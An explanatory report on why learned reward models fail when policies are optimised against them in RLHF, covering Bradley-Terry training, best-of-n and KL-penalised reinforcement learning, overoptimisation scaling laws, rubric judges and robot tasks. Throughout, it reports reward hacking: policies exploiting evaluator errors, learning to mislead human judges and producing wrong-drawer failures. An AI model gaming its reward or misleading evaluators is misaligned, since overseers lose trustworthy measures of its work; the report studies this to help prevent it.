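# Why learned reward models fail on the outputs of policies optimised against them, and whether econometrics and control theory met the same problem

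## What is a learned reward model, and when is an input outside its training distribution?

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores how good an output is with a single number. The output is usually a text written in reply to a prompt. Developers train the model on human judgements, then use its scores to improve a second system, the policy, which writes the texts. They use a model because human judgement is slow and expensive. A team of contractors can compare tens of thousands of answers, but a policy in training needs a new score for every text it tries. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn raw language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

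Developers care about the true reward, which is how careful human judges would rate a text. As a stand-in, they use the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. The two agree fairly well on the kind of text the reward model was trained on. But as a policy changes to score higher, it starts to produce other kinds of text, and some of these score far above their true reward.

### From comparisons to scores

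Training starts from comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. To build the reward model, they took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

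To get from pairs to numbers they needed an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the data.

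Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the weights more. The penalty is computed only on pairs in the data set, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of a text unlike any that people compared.

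Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors who had supplied training data, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors who had not. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the models did about as well as the data allowed on the usual test, which is held-out accuracy on new comparisons from the same source.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

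The simpler way, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the original policy, and as n grows the selected answers become less typical of that policy.

The standard measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and an initial policy π₀, on a prompt x, it is

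KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. At one nat, an answer sampled from the new policy is, on geometric average, e (about 2.7) times as probable under the new policy as under the old one.

For best-of-n sampling, researchers long took the divergence to be exactly log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without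 limit as n increases. The paper also shows that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is a ceiling on the probability of any single answer. Any particular long answer usually has a tiny probability, so the formula is close for long answers and moderate n, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

Reinforcement learning, the second way, does change the weights. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually one called proximal policy optimisation) nudges the policy towards answers that scored well. Developers seldom maximise the score alone. They choose π to maximise

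E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average E runs over prompts x and over answers y that the policy π writes, and the positive number β sets the price of moving away from the initial policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the second term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it holds the outputs near those that the reward model saw in training.

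The second reason deserves a closer look, because this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The score appears in an exponent, and so does any error in the score. If β = 0.1 and the reward model scores a text one point too high, the error alone multiplies that text's probability, relative to texts with correct scores, by e^10, or about 22,000. A text that the initial policy would have written once in a billion tries stays rare, but one it would have written once in ten thousand may come to dominate the output. The penalty therefore limits how much an error can change the policy, but does not correct the error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not even keep the policy near the reward model's training data when, as is common, the texts compared in that data came from somewhere other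 than the initial policy.

### Inputs that arrive and inputs that the score selects

An input is out of distribution for a model when it is rare or absent in the model's training data. A language model gives every possible string of words a probability above zero, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so no answer is impossible under the initial policy. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a training set of a few tens of thousands of comparisons.

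Unfamiliar inputs can reach a model in two ways. In passive shift, the cause is unrelated to the model's errors, as when users begin to write in another language or a new topic comes up. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) give a clear example in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model for English summaries and machine-translated the test material into French, Spanish and German. With everything in English, the model picked the better summary 72.3% of the time. Translating only the source posts lowered this to 70.3%, and translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%, a noticeable but moderate loss. The translation software had no access to the reward model's scores, so it could not favour summaries that the model overrated.

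In optimisation-induced shift, inputs appear because the model scores them highly. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) formalised this as "feedback covariate shift", with protein engineering as its main case. An engineer measures some proteins, fits a model that predicts a desirable property from the sequence, and then searches for new sequences with high predictions. The true relationship between sequence and property stays the same, but the distribution of sequences changes. Unlike the test inputs in ordinary covariate shift, the new sequences are not statistically independent of the training data, because a model fitted to a different sample would make different mistakes and lead the search to different sequences. In an experiment in *Beyond the training set* (2023), predicted scores rose during one such search, but most of the late designs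 failed basic requirements for a working protein.

A small numerical case shows how selection does this. It comes from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A policy has three possible answers. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the third answer has in abundance, and its scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On pairs of different answers drawn from this policy the reward model is right 92% of the time, since it goes wrong only when the rare third answer is in the pair. Now apply best-of-n sampling:

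| n | Share of third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selection helps at first because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first, but later it mostly picks the third. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, while the true reward is well below its starting value by n = 100. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in roughly these terms.

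The policy could always produce the third answer, but did so too rarely to matter until a search for high scores began. In RLHF, training is that search. Ackermann and colleagues describe how a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers loses accuracy as the policy moves away from them. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The second kind of shift, caused by optimisation, is the one that makes a reward model fail on the outputs of a policy optimised against it.

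### Measuring true reward

The table could list true reward because its numbers were made up. Nobody can directly observe the true reward of a real text, so experimenters have to use a substitute.

Human judges are the obvious choice, since true reward is defined in terms of them, but their labels are costly and noisy. The researchers in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Their paper also reports that in an earlier project, hired labellers gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. A worse problem is that a policy can learn to please judges without getting better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which human approval of a policy's answers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, while correctness barely changed. The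 judges also approved a larger share of the wrong answers. These judges had limited information, and the "careful human judges" in the definition of true reward must be better than that, which would make their labels cost even more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimise against a proxy, up to best-of-60,000, and measure the gold score at every point.

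This design has made precise measurement possible, but its ground truth is another neural network. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's. The proxy and gold models may also overrate the same outputs, and the experiment cannot detect errors they share. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The concern also applies to newer models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model from the same family as the proxies, Qwen3, and acknowledges that part of the advantage it measured could reflect this shared family rather than human preference.

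The third option is to train a second reward model on real human comparisons and use it only for measurement, not optimisation. If the policy has learned to exploit quirks of the first model, the second should give its outputs lower scores. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with a larger and more accurate model than the ones they optimised against. Because it had learned from the same comparisons, they warned that its errors might be correlated with those of the smaller models, and they added a separate language model as another judge. A gap between two reward models' scores is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the lack of a gap is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

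### Two older fields with the same task

People fitted models to data and acted on the predictions long before RLHF. Econometricians use utility estimation to infer what people value from their choices, for example how much a commuter would pay for a shorter journey. They assume a formula for utility and estimate its few coefficients. Control engineers use system identification to estimate a model of a physical system (the "plant") from records of its inputs and outputs, often to design a controller for it.

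Reward models link scores to choices in the same way as this older work, but they produce the scores differently. The logit model of consumer choice uses the same logistic function as Bradley-Terry, and Liu and colleagues show that reward learning becomes an ordinary logistic regression if one trains only the network's last layer. An economist may have five coefficients to estimate. The last layer alone of a reward model built on GPT-3 would have 12,288, and in practice developers also train the layers beneath it.

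Economists and control engineers met the same problem if they chose prices, policies or control inputs because a fitted model rated them highly, and the model then proved wrong at exactly those points. The small number of parameters in their models does not by itself show that a search had nothing to exploit.

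## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimised against a learned reward?

In most experiments, true reward rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. When the peak occurs depends on the reward model's size, how much feedback it was trained on and whether researchers update it during policy training. The earliest clear cases come from video games, where researchers could measure the true reward exactly from the game's score.

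### Training against a fixed reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. Their reward model learned from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long, and they normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they instead collected every comparison at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Human error can't explain this, since in these tests a program made the comparisons from the real score. The researchers blamed the agent's changing behaviour, which kept leading it into situations unlike those in the early clips, and said the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

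In a harder test, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent and a reward model together on each of nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Then they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's scores rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The frozen model had been good enough to train one successful agent, but all its corrections had concerned that agent's behaviour, and the new agent found other ways to earn high scores from it.

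The same thing happened with text and human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the initial one and others moved very far (one by about 250 nats). People then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimisation gave better summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. They used an early version of their reward model, so the exact position of the peak means little today.

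Metrics that aren't learned can also fail under optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues optimised against ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with their learned reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the policy improved. It agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from the initial policy, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback.

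### The curve in numbers

Gao and colleagues could trace this curve in detail because they used their gold reward model in place of human judges. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of many sizes and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the results so that one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

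Two simple formulas fitted the results. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Then the gold score is

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The positive numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain.

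Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, numbers chosen to make the sums easy:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

True quality always peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n. In this example, a few hundred samples per prompt bring the policy near the peak, and it would take millions to lose the whole gain.

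Reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

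A curve with two free parameters can fit many things after the fact, so it matters that the best-of-n formula was also tested as a prediction. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when the experiment was run up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The position of the peak also depended on the reward model's size and training data. In larger reward models b was smaller, and it shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a much better result, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same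 KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. That comparison rests on only two policy sizes.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy reward can't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy reward were the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward were also normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward would then select partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances were equal, true reward would rise by half a point for each point of proxy reward gained. Other variances would change that fraction, but true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model's failures out of distribution, where a feature that used to go with quality no longer does.

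### What the KL penalty does

Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent this fall, but Gao and colleagues found that it raised only the proxy reward. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths, and at any given KL divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no higher gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

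If this is right in general, a developer still has to find the peak, and real training has no gold model to find it with. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how much the policy can change in one update. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

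KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, partly because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

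### How much the feedback can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may use. In a simplified model, the gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

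where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt.

The bound combines a limit on how far the policy moves with a limit on the data. A policy that moves at most K nats can gain no more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of which answers are good. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the model, each answer's quality is independent of the rest, so the data provide no evidence that an answer outside the comparisons is better than average. A policy can at most choose the best suitable answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only about as fast as √(2 log N).

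More feedback therefore brings diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times the data yields a gain roughly 40% larger. The same relationship suggests that the KL limit should grow with log M, by about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles.

Independence is a strong assumption, since real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The formula nevertheless fitted an experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, and the experiment could not distinguish it from √(log M) for that proxy. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing samples, so the formula has not yet been tested on a policy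 trained by reinforcement learning, or with human judges.

The theory also predicts that true quality will reach a ceiling rather than decline. An ideal user of the data would stay at that ceiling, because it would score unfamiliar answers as average. True quality falls because a trained network scores some unfamiliar answers far too high.

### The same curve with rubrics

By 2026 many researchers had replaced the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The policy still optimises against the output of a neural network, although this network is not strictly a reward model because it doesn't need to be trained on human comparisons for the task.

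In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, with a cheap language model as judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Both the cheap judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, about 22 points from its peak.

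The stronger judge may be wrong too, so the size of the gap between the two curves proves little, and Yang and colleagues rely on the curves' direction instead. A judge that is too strict by a constant amount would lower its whole curve, but could not make it turn down while the other rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce this pattern, so they also looked at the answers. These had become repetitive and template-like, which makes a real decline the more likely explanation.

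Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut for satisfying one criterion does not earn a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced list, which keeps their scores comparable. On science questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training by 6 to 7 points but did not stop the decline. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points when all were kept.

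The damage also varies widely between reward models. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports training runs for agents that operate a computer, where written rules can check whether a task succeeded. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to the reward model rose more than the rule-based pass rate. The excess was 25.0 percentage points with CUAJudge and 4.2 with SeekJudge, the paper's own method. A third reward model, OS-Themis, had the smallest excess, at 2.9 points, but it was also very strict. Its pass rate started 16.9 points below the rule-based one and rose by only 7.9, so there was less room for a false gain.

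### When success and one kind of failure rise together

Measuring true quality will show a peak followed by a fall, but it can miss the failure described in *CRITICHACK* (2026). Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a neural reward model that scores camera images of the attempt. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but attempts that opened a different drawer and left the middle one closed also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 (within the margin of error), so the reward model caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

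The factor exp(r/β) in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective explains what happened. An outcome becomes more common if it scores well above the others it can replace, even if it doesn't score above success. Most of the robot's early failures achieved almost nothing and received low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Suppose, with invented scores, that success and the wrong drawer both earn 0.6, that all other failures earn 0.1, and that β = 0.5. If the three outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, they end at about 30%, 25% and 45%, so training has replaced some useless attempts with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures.

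A developer who checked the reward model before training would have found little wrong. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were easy to tell from successes. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The task success rate during training would also have looked fine.

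Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict failures in a second task, where the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. From the initial policy's attempts alone, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. They also repaired the reward for the drawer task by rendering the images again with every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. Successes then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9. On a physical robot, policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before that training and 10.8% with the repaired reward.

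Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer, which an average success rate alone cannot show. If opening a wrong drawer is no worse than doing nothing, true reward rose. If it does as much harm as a success does good, the two changes roughly cancel out.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

All these reward models stayed fixed while the policy changed. The obvious remedy is to retrain them on the policy's current outputs, as OpenAI researchers already did in some runs for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

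The best evidence that collecting fresh comparisons during training works still comes from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, who found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With fresh comparisons, a trick that raised the reward model's score without raising the game score soon became common in the agent's play, so it appeared in the clips being compared. Clips showing the trick lost, and training on those results lowered the score the reward model gave it. Performance still sometimes dipped before the correction, especially when the labels contained errors.

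This remedy works only if the judges can recognise the trick. In most of these runs the judge was a program with access to the true score. Human contractors did clearly worse in three of the games, partly because they tried to encourage promising behaviour and rewarded the wrong thing. For text, where a wrong answer can persuade a hurried reader, new labels may contain the same mistake as the old ones.

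Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model between rounds, but did not test the estimate. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score is higher by b·d·log k than if it covers the same distance in one round. In the earlier example, with b = 0.5 and d ≈ 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a score of 1.36. This assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first one was for the initial policy, and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total. They expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short, so the estimate is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

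The usual objection to fully retraining the reward model in every round is the amount of computation, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call prohibitive in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their method, which needs less computation, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of that model after each step. It raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. However, it uses no new human labels. Each update treats the answer that currently scores highest as the winner and the one that scores lowest as the loser. If the policy has found an answer that the reward model badly overrates, the update will tend to reinforce the error. The higher win rates show that the method helps overall, but it can't replace new human judgements of what the policy has started to do.

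Like ordinary reward models, rubrics need updating. *CARE* (2026) describes fresh human feedback as the standard remedy for ordinary reward models, but a slow and costly one. It proposes updating the rubrics during training as new exploits appear.

### Do developers now avoid neural reward models?

Developers avoid learned reward models for some tasks, and the clearest statement of this comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company preferred fixed rules wherever a rule could check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against test cases. It considered such rules harder to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, because the company had seen policies exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning and because retraining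 them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But rules can't capture whether a reply is helpful or a poem is good, so for R1, the finished product, the company brought back neural reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking, the common name for exploiting flaws in a reward. A plot in DeepSeek's paper shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on programming contests falls. That reward model was meant to measure helpfulness, not contest performance, so the plot is more direct evidence of a loss of ability under optimisation than of a loss of helpfulness.

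DeepSeek did not rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, either. In training R1-Zero and in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, it set the penalty's weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited recent changes much more than the policy's total drift from its starting point.

Other developers also moved to rule-based rewards. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, credits R1's success with making these rewards prominent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often use them in fine-tuning. Neural judges have remained in use alongside them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developer's report on the language model of that name, describes rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following, and a neural reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that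 rules can't check. For science and mathematics questions, the developer chose a neural verifier over an available rule-based checker because it gave results 2.0% better on average. One report can't show what the whole industry does, and most leading companies publish little about their rewards.

Rubric-based rewards still rely on a neural network. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge that applies the rubric is a language model trained to reproduce the median grades of several stronger models. Optimising a policy for high scores from this judge can exploit its errors, and the same kind of optimisation lowered the quality of medical and science answers in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

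## Why does high accuracy on held-out data not prevent the failure?

Held-out accuracy is an average over the test data, so a reward model can badly misjudge a kind of output that is rare in that data with almost no effect on the average. Policy optimisation can then make that kind of output common.

### How far the average error can grow

Write e(y) for the size of the reward model's error on an answer y, and suppose that the reward model's training data came from the initial policy π₀. The average error under a new policy π is the sum of π(y) · e(y) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(y) gives

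average error under π = average, over answers from π₀, of [π(y) / π₀(y)] · e(y).

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, which measures how many times as common an answer is under the new policy as under the old one. The size of an error can't be negative, so putting the largest ratio, C, in place of every ratio can only increase the result:

average error under π ≤ C × average error under π₀.

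For best-of-n sampling, C is at most n, because the method can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula for the probability of returning an answer. For the top-scoring answer, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the answer's probability in a single draw. This is close to np when np is small, so a rare answer that the reward model ranks first becomes almost n times as common.

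Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is off by 0.01 on average. The average error under best-of-16 is then at most 0.16, but under best-of-100 the bound is 1, which is the largest error possible on this scale.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a sharper bound from the squared error. If ε is the root-mean-square error under the initial policy, the average error under best-of-n is at most ε√n. Their bound on the loss of true reward relative to a good reference policy has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows as ε√n. Together they reproduce the rise and fall of true reward seen in experiments. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at the rate ε√n (up to logarithmic factors), so a better proof could not remove the second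 term.

Reinforcement learning has no cap like n, because a policy can learn to give the same answer every time, and the density ratio for that answer is then 1/π₀(y), however large that is. If the scores span a bounded range R, a KL penalty restores a cap of e^(R/β), but this is about 485 million when R = 2 and β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the average density ratio. An answer's weight then grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and the largest ratio in the same example is about 20.

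### An overrated answer that tests miss

Imagine a kind of answer that the initial policy produces once in a million tries and that the reward model badly overrates. It could be any answer in some odd format. (Almost any particular long answer is much rarer than one in a million, so it makes more sense to think of a kind.)

If a developer tests the reward model on a sample of 10,000 answers, there is a 99% chance that none of them is of this kind. Even if the reward model's error on such answers is as large as the scale allows, they add only a millionth of the scale to the average error. If it gets every pair containing such an answer wrong, its accuracy on pairs of answers falls by about two in a million. For a 95% chance of seeing even one example, the developer would need people to judge about three million answers, and might then take the one surprising label for a judge's mistake.

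A policy that gives only answers of this kind, in the same relative proportions as before, has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the initial policy. The density ratio for these answers is a million, so the average error rises from a millionth of the scale to the whole scale. The most heavily optimised summarisation policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a much larger KL divergence from its initial policy.

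A policy can also go part of the way. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for the KL divergence when a policy raises the share of one rare output and otherwise behaves as before. For an initial share of one in a million, it gives:

| New share of the overrated kind | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

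A KL divergence of about one nat therefore allows one answer in ten to be of the overrated kind. Best-of-6 sampling has almost the same KL divergence but can raise the share only to six in a million. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be small even when the largest ratio is not.

Whether training takes this route depends on the size of the error and on β. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, answers of the overrated kind make up half the total once they score 13.8β above the rest, which is 1.4 points when β = 0.1. Real training must also find these answers, because reinforcement learning rewards only what the policy writes. A run that samples a hundred thousand answers will probably never produce one by chance, but training can still reach them in steps if milder versions are more common and the reward model overrates those too.

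Kwa and colleagues showed that a limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the proxy reward a policy can gain from errors if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that chance is 1/t². Outputs that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points then have an initial probability of one in a million. Raising their share to 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. Outputs overrated by at least a million points are far rarer, but raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points and requires only 0.00015 nats. By favouring rarer outputs with even larger errors, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero, while its true reward barely changes.

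Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors is much more reassuring. If these errors are independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and most of their tests suggested light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found one about 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The heavy-tailed failure therefore looks unlikely for these two models. However, they acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of true reward, in which case light tails guarantee little.

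### Noise alone also disappoints

A selected output can have too high a score even when the reward model has no systematic errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it will be too high by 1.54 on average.

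Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

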